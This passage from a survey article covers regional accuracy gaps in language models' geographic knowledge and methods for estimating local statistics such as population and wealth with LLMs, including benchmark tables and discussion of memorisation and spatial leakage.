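| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Accuracy was not related to favouritism. The most and least accurate models had almost the same bias score, and two equally accurate models had very different scores.

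A model can favour some regions even when its ratings show little bias. GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly every location the same rating for morality, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.10 with infant survival. But when Manvi and colleagues averaged over the probabilities it gave to each possible first digit, the correlation rose to 0.55. The model favoured richer places, but by too little to change most of its answers. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 neutral prompts that make a model choose between regions. This test could detect small preferences, but it could also exaggerate them, because a model that gives one region a 51% chance may choose it every time.

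Models also treat places unequally in ordinary writing tasks. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi examined five models' travel recommendations and stories set in particular places, and found disparities that favoured wealthier countries.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models are more accurate overall, but audits still find regional gaps. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4.1, with questions about events in 22 countries since 2015, based on the events that Wikipedia lists for each country and year. Accuracy was at least 20 points lower for 12 of the countries than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. They repeated the comparison using only events before 2023, to make sure that all of them were in the models' training period, and nine countries were still at least 20 points behind.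 Some of these figures rest on few questions. For example, only 31 of the English questions are about events in the Democratic Republic of the Congo before 2023. Across countries, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with GDP and only 0.15 with population.

Other recent tests point the same way:

- *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model it tested checked statements from the Global North, such as North America, more accurately than those from the Global South.
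- *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) had models reconstruct recorded journeys. Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models did up to 50% worse in Africa than in North America. GPT-4.1 did unusually well in South Asia, where most of the journeys were hikes in Bhutan.
- *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, found the lowest scores for Africa and Asia in every model family and at every size.

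In contrast, *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that four models gave more accurate national statistics, such as the number of AI publications in a year, for countries in the Global South. It warns that the difference may not reflect better knowledge of those countries. Its scoring would accept an answer of 40 publications when the true number is 44, but treat 12,000 as a fabrication when the true number is 15,000. The verified statistics also did not cover a neutral sample of countries.

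Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models in these audits. Their collection, *INCLUDE-2.0*, contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, most of them from local school exams, professional tests and licence tests. They separated widely documented facts about a region, such as major historical events, from knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments or local historical figures. The table gives accuracy on both kinds of question in the original language, and on local knowledge after translation into English as well.

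| Model | Widely documented | Local | Local, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.4% | 62.5% | 55.7% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 14.5 points from widely documented to local knowledge, about the same drop as for much weaker open-weight models. The comparison is between kinds of knowledge rather than between rich and poor countries, but some questions that models missed in both languages were concentrated in particular countries.

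These audits each use their own questions and scoring, so they don't show whether the gaps have narrowed since 2023. Nobody appears to have rerun WorldBench, or repeated the ratings by Manvi and colleagues, with the leading models of late 2026.

### Uneven text, shared names and English test sets

Uneven coverage in the training text is the most likely cause of these regional differences. Decoupes and Guille cite an estimate that only 18.7% of documents in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, can be linked to a location, and that cities, prosperous areas and English-speaking areas are overrepresented. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit of text, speech and video collections in which South American material made up less than 0.2% on average, with no sign of improvement. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for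 climate action* (2026) similarly reports that models estimated public opinion more accurately for countries with higher internet use and GDP per person.

Models can fail to recall facts that appear in their training text. The World Bank publishes the same statistics for rich and poor countries, and the models in WorldBench had probably seen its data. But when their answers mentioned the World Bank, the average error was still 0.465. Repetition seems to matter more. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also concludes that factual recall improves with both model size and how often a topic appears in the training text. Many news articles report a rich country's unemployment rate, but a poor country's may appear in little more than a table.

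Shared names cause another kind of error. Truong and colleagues gave models lists of towns and asked which town in each list was far from the others. One list included Rye in Australia, but a model mistook it for the English town and answered wrongly. A model that takes a name to mean the most famous place with that name will make this error more often in countries where settlers reused European names. Ambiguous names also make coverage hard to measure. Godey and colleagues counted mentions of countries instead of towns because a search for Fully, a town in Switzerland, would also find every use of the English word "fully".

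Test sets can overstate or understate regional gaps in accuracy. Gurnee and Tegmark's world collection includes only places whose English Wikipedia articles are read fairly often. In a poorly covered country, this leaves mostly famous places, which makes the model look more accurate there than it is. It also leaves the probe few training examples from that country, which has the opposite effect. Tests in English can miss what a model knows in another language, as the INCLUDE-2.0 results show.

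An unbalanced test can also hide regional gaps in accuracy behind a good average. North America makes up 78% of ListQA, so a model that scored 80% there and 40% elsewhere would still score 71% overall. *MultiGlobeQA* (Böckling, Nosova et al., 2026) avoids this by sampling separately from countries at four income levels and from areas with low, medium and high population density. Its 46,060 questions about distances, borders and other spatial relations cover 201 countries and territories.

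### Attempts to reduce the gaps

Retrieval, in which a model searches for documents and reads them before answering, gave the most encouraging early result. In WorldBench, it cut the average error of a model from the company Cohere from 0.416 to 0.231. The gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about the same as the gap between random groups of countries. However, this result comes from a single model, and World Bank statistics are easy to find online for any country.

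Retrieval worked less evenly on harder questions. Böckling and colleagues compared how nine models answered from memory, with access to a geographic database, and with all relevant facts supplied. The table gives the range of gaps across the models, in percentage points.

| Source of information | Accuracy for high-income minus low-income countries |
|---|---|
| Memory | −0.2 to +5.8 |
| Database search | −8.6 to +8.6 |
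| Relevant facts supplied | +2.3 to +9.0 |

When models answered from memory, the gaps between high- and low-income countries were small, but this is not encouraging because every model scored below a baseline that always gave the most common answer to each type of question. With database search, four models did better on high-income countries and five on low-income ones. Supplying the facts raised overall accuracy, but every model was then less accurate on low-income countries than on high-income ones. The supplied text was typically 1.4 times as long for high-income countries, so the gap may reflect uneven database coverage as well as the models. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) also found that retrieval affected countries differently.

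Asking in the local language helps some models. In INCLUDE-2.0, translating questions into English lowered the four commercial models' accuracy on local knowledge by 6 to 12 points. Poor translation could explain some of that loss, but it was 5 to 8 points larger than the loss on questions unrelated to any region, such as mathematics. Most of the open-weight models did better in English. In TiEBe, the choice of language changed accuracy by less than 3 points for 10 of 16 countries, but accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and Tok Pisin, spoken in Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, so asking in the local language may not help the countries that most need better accuracy.

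Further training can improve some of a model's skills while harming others. Truong and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on their own tasks. The model got better at several calculations, such as finding the area of a polygon, but its accuracy at telling apart places with the same name fell by 17 points.

Users can sometimes detect unreliable answers by asking the same question several times. Moayeri and colleagues asked each question five times and found that answers varied more for countries with larger errors. The correlation was 0.75 for population but only about 0.3 to 0.4 for most other statistics, so consistent answers can still be wrong.

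## Estimating population, income and other local statistics with language models

Governments and social scientists often need figures for small areas, such as a district's income or a village's population. Most countries hold a census only about once a decade. *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping* (Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) points out that household surveys in poorer countries are costly and infrequent, and often leave gaps in remote or fast-changing regions. A national survey may also reach few or no households in a given district. Statisticians then use small area estimation, which supplements the few local answers with results from other areas and with other data (*Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, 2026).

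Satellite images are a popular source of local statistics because they cover the whole world, but many things that affect living standards are not visible from above. Language models are another possible source because their training text describes many places. Gupta and colleagues predicted facts about countries from word vectors in 2015, and later studies try to predict similar facts about villages, counties and neighbourhoods.

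### GeoLLM

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *GeoLLM*, trained models to rate locations on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. They built each prompt in four steps:

1. Give the location's latitude and longitude.
2. Add its address from OpenStreetMap, a free online map, from the neighbourhood up to the country.
3. List the ten nearest named places within 100 km, each with its distance and compass direction.
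4. End with the name of the quantity and the scale, such as "Asset Wealth (On a Scale from 0.0 to 9.9):".

Manvi and colleagues fine-tuned the models by training them further on prompts with the correct ratings attached. One prompt described a spot near Manchok in northern Nigeria, with Jankasa 9.1 km to the north and Kagoro 12 km to the west, and the correct rating for wealth was 2.1. For unevenly spread quantities, the researchers sorted the true values into 100 bins with equal numbers of places, so a rating of 9.0 for population density means that a place is in about the top tenth.

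The nine tasks covered population density worldwide, four measures from household surveys in 48 countries, and four statistics for American ZIP codes. The training sets had 100, 1,000 or 10,000 places, and the test sets had 2,000. The score was r², the squared correlation between estimated and true ratings. Unlike R², it doesn't penalise a model whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. The table gives r² after training on 1,000 places.

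| Task | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Prompt information only | Five nearest places | Night lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density, world | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Household wealth | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Women's education | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sanitation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Women's body mass index | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
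| Population, US | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Mean income, US | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Hispanic ratio, US | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Home value, US | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The "five nearest places" baseline averages the true values of the closest places in the training data, and "night lights" uses satellite images of brightness after dark. The "prompt information only" baseline is the most useful for judging what a language model adds. It is a standard machine-learning method that receives the same coordinates, distances and names but was not trained on any other text. GPT-3.5 beat it by a wide margin on every task, so most of the difference must come from what GPT-3.5 had learned before fine-tuning.

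With coordinates alone, GPT-3.5's r² for population density fell from 0.73 to 0.22, and Llama 2's fell to zero. Removing only the coordinates lowered GPT-3.5's r² by just 0.01. The models evidently drew on what they had learned about named places, so the results are little evidence of whether they could locate a place from its coordinates alone.

GPT-3.5 estimated wealth in Africa with an r² of 0.72 after training on 10,000 places, about 3,700 of them African. Manvi and colleagues compare this with 0.56 to 0.71 in three earlier satellite studies, but the comparison is loose because the satellite scores come from separate papers. The survey organisers also shift the published coordinates by up to 2 km in towns and 10 km in the countryside to protect respondents' privacy, which limits the accuracy of all methods.

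### Estimates from activations

GeoLLM changes the model's weights and uses its written answer as the estimate. In the Bank of England working paper *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) left the model unchanged and fitted a probe to its activations. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", recorded the last token's activation in layer 25 of 32, and used ridge regression to predict the statistic from that activation.

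They used 37 statistics for 3,142 American counties, 401 German districts, 374 British districts and 244 regions of the European Union. To test the regression, they held out whole American states, EU countries or other large regions. The table shows how well the regression's estimates and the numbers the model wrote to complete the same sentences each match the true values, measured by rank correlation.

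| Statistic | Activations | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| School leavers qualified for university, German districts | 0.65 | 0.07 |
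| Unemployment rate, EU regions | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| GDP per person, EU regions | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Estimates from the model's activations were better than its written answers for 31 of the 37 statistics, and the gap was largest for obscure ones. For common statistics, the written answers were often as good or better. The model gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, but for other American statistics it tended to repeat a few round-looking guesses.

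The probe has an advantage, though, because it trains on true values of the statistic. It could learn from them that overdue mortgages are common in a certain kind of county and use the activations only to recognise that kind of county, even if the model itself had not learned that link. With only 25 labelled places, the probe already beat the written answers by 0.05 on average.

A second experiment removed most of this advantage. Buckmann and colleagues trained a small neural network on the true values of the other statistics and, for the statistic of interest, on the model's written answers. The network was given no true values for that statistic, but its estimates were still more accurate than the written answers by an average of 0.07. This is better evidence that the activations contain information missing from the answers.

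Having the model reason before answering did not reliably recover that information. Qwen QwQ, a reasoning model, used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the ordinary model it was built from. It did much better on the three county statistics on which the ordinary model did worst, but it was not consistently better on the others, and the probe still beat both models on most statistics. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

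Researchers disagree about how generally language models encode more knowledge than their outputs show. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that scoring answers from the activations of three models revealed 40% more factual knowledge on average than scoring them from the models' outputs. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concluded that hidden states mostly do not contain more knowledge than the outputs.

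For a statistician, the more practical uses are filling gaps in a table and estimating figures for smaller areas than an agency publishes. Adding the activations to standard methods for missing values cut the average error for American counties by 14%. Buckmann and colleagues also trained the probe on states and applied it to counties. Its estimates were better than the model's written answers for most statistics, but worse than guessing for population. One possible reason is that a state's unemployment rate is similar to those of its counties, while its population is the sum of theirs.

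### Features, cities and neighbourhoods

A model can also help estimate a statistic that it cannot give directly. In *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o which features of a city were likely to affect a quantity and had it rate each city on those features. They then trained an ordinary prediction method on the ratings and compared this approach with asking GPT-4o for the quantity directly, on 41 tasks ranging from air pollution to taxi trips.

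GPT-4o's direct answers had smaller errors than always guessing the average on only 12 of the 41 tasks. Predictions based on its ratings had smaller errors than guessing the average on all 41, though sometimes narrowly. The second result is slightly inflated because Li and colleagues tried several prediction methods and reported the best result for each task.

The model has a similar advisory role in two other systems. In *GeoSEE* (2024) it chooses data sources for a region, and in *GeoReg* (2025) its prior knowledge constrains a regression fitted to a few examples. In *GeoGR^2* (2025), a model uses spatial statistics to revise its own estimates over several rounds. Before revision, older models such as GPT-3.5 often estimated GDP and infant mortality less accurately than simple methods that use nearby values.

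More recent work estimates statistics for individual neighbourhoods. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to estimate household income in three cities without any training examples. The model correctly located the broad rich and poor areas but gave neighbouring areas values that were too similar. Adding data on how people move around the city improved its income estimates by up to 0.065 in rank correlation, but had mixed effects on its estimates of population density and crime.

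In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) tested how accurately language models estimate the populations of census tracts, the areas into which the US census divides counties. They used tracts in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The median error was 15% to 25% across nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7. Regressions that used land area and location, fitted to the rest of the county, had errors of 15% to 23%. The models were therefore about as accurate as a simple local regression, but they needed no local data beyond the description in the prompt.

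Their answers did not add up. A tract's population is exactly the sum of its block groups' populations, yet the sums of GPT-6.1 Sol's block-group answers differed from its tract answers by a median of 12%, more than random variation between runs could explain. Shah and colleagues attribute this to answers that move towards a typical size. For example, a model's answers might always fall halfway between the true value and a typical value of 4,000 people for a tract or 1,200 for a block group. For a tract with six block groups of 1,000 people each, its answers would be 5,000 for the tract and 1,100 for each block group. The block-group answers would add up to 6,600, which is 32% more than the tract answer.

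In a larger test, 60 of the tracts contained a single block group, so the tract and the block group were the same area. Three models gave estimates 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called the area a block group instead of a tract. A researcher who mapped such answers at both levels could mistake this gap for a real difference.

Since the block-group answers contain separate information, adding them up can give a better estimate for the tract than asking about the tract directly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this reduced the typical error in population from a factor of about 1.20 to 1.14. Asking about a tract twelve times and averaging the answers hardly helped.

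### Figures the model may remember

If a model has memorised a published table, a test on that table overstates how well it can estimate figures for places that are in no table. How much a model memorises seems to depend on how widely a figure circulates. Average home values for 200 American cities are available online, and GPT-4o's estimates of them had a tenth of the error from guessing the overall average for every city. Estimates based on its ratings of city features, which contain no prices, reduced the error from guessing the average by less than a quarter.

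Models show much less sign of recalling figures for smaller areas. All three models in Shah and colleagues' larger test gave Cook County's exact 2020 population every time, but none matched the published count in more than 3 of its roughly 890 tract answers, so those answers must be estimates.

Researchers have several ways to guard against memorisation:

- They can use data that the public cannot freely download. Murugaboopathy and colleagues make this argument for the African household surveys they used, though reports based on the surveys are public. When they removed the 10% of search results that mentioned the survey or its wealth index, accuracy hardly changed.
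- They can collect estimates before the true figures come out. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) did this for 16 American economic indicators. On average, four models did worse than the consensus of human forecasters on 12 of them.
- They can compare a model with one that cannot have seen the answer. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, used models trained only on text from before a fixed date. Given just a date, these models could still tell years of strong growth from weak ones better than chance, with a score of up to 0.64 where 0.5 is chance. Beating chance is therefore not proof of memory, but beating such a model on the same questions is good evidence of it.

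The last two tests concern national figures. Both would work for counties or districts too.

### Leakage between neighbouring areas

Neighbouring places tend to have similar statistics, so a method tested on a random split can score well by copying the values of nearby training places. Spatially blocked testing prevents this by holding out whole areas, such as districts.

In a hypothetical example, six villages lie along a road, with two close together in each of three districts. The method being tested predicts that each village is as wealthy as the nearest village in the training data, and uses no other information about the villages.

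| Village | District | True wealth | Prediction, one village left out | Prediction, whole district left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 24 | 50 |
| 2 | A | 24 | 20 | 50 |
| 3 | B | 50 | 54 | 24 |
| 4 | B | 54 | 50 | 36 |
| 5 | C | 36 | 40 | 54 |
| 6 | C | 40 | 36 | 54 |

When one village is left out at a time, the copying method misses by 4 points every time and its R² is 0.90. When whole districts are left out, its R² falls to −2.35. A model that had learned something about each village from text, used none of the training values and always missed by 6 points would have an R² of 0.77 in both tests. It would rank below the copying method in the first test and above it in the second.

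Real scores fall less, but the drop can be large. Murugaboopathy and colleagues collected wealth scores for about 60,000 African neighbourhoods surveyed between 1990 and 2020. They had Llama 4 Maverick estimate each neighbourhood's wealth from its location and the survey year and justify the estimate. They converted the text into embeddings and used ridge regression to predict the wealth scores from them. The table gives R² for this method, for satellite images, and for the two combined.

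| Source | Random split | Countries left out | Years left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the model | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Satellite images | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Text did slightly better than images in the random split, but not in countries left out of training. Combining the two still worked best, although the score for left-out countries varied widely depending on which ones were left out (95% interval 0.34 to 0.72). Letting a model search the web did not help. GPT-4.1 Nano scored 0.62 from memory and 0.61 with search results in the random split, and the gap was wider for left-out countries.

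Copying neighbours explains only part of this fall. A probe trained on some Kenyan neighbourhoods also learns Kenya's average wealth, which is legitimate when filling gaps in a Kenyan survey. For a country with no survey, only the score on countries left out of training is relevant.

GeoLLM's scores are harder to interpret, because Manvi and colleagues checked that no place was in both the training and test sets but do not describe separating the two sets geographically. They note that with larger training sets, test places are closer to training places. Their baselines suggest that leakage is a minor problem for population density worldwide, where averaging the values of the five nearest training places gave an r² of only 0.11. GPT-3.5 reached 0.61 after training on only 100 places, most of which must have been hundreds of kilometres from a typical test place. Leakage could matter more for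 household wealth, where averaging the nearest five of 10,000 training places gave 0.59, compared with 0.75 for GPT-3.5.

Buckmann and colleagues' results are better protected against leakage because they held out whole states or regions. Some leakage can remain, since a county in a held-out state may have neighbours in a state used for training.

### Places without official figures

A model can also estimate a place's wealth from its reputation. The biased ratings of residents' intelligence and morality described earlier show that models hold such associations, and *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) warns that such associations do the most harm where open data are scarcest. An agency that allocated aid using model estimates could overlook a poor district in a region known for its wealth. Correlation scores can hide this bias, because r² within a country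 does not change if a model's estimates for every district there are 10 points too low. A test should therefore also report the average error for each region.

Training on true values can correct a constant bias, but not a bias that varies across places the training data don't cover. GeoLLM's errors looked fairly even on a world map, but GPT-3.5's average error was 16% larger for places with below-median population density than for the rest, and 11% larger for places with below-median wealth.

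Estimates can also be out of date, because a model's knowledge stops when its training ends and much of its text about a town may be years older. The regression scored 0.61 on years left out of its training, which shows that it carries over from one year to another. The test does not show that the model can estimate what has happened since its own training, because Llama 4 was trained on text written after all of the surveys. After a war or a flood, a recent satellite image would be a safer source.

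The hardest problem is that researchers can check estimates only where official figures exist. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025), which uses machine-learning methods other than language models, has the same problem because some of the territories it covers have never had a published estimate. Places with official figures tend to be richer and better documented, and regional audits suggest that models have more information about such places, so estimates for places without figures are probably less accurate.

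Checking whether estimates add up, as Shah and colleagues did, is a partial test of accuracy that needs no official figures. Across their nine settings, the models whose block-group estimates came closest to adding up also tended to have the smallest errors for tracts (rank correlation 0.83). But multiplying each tract's area by the county's average density gives figures that add up perfectly yet have a median error of 62%.

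A small survey in some of the missing districts would check the estimates more directly. It could also improve them, since Buckmann and colleagues' probes needed only a few dozen labelled places.
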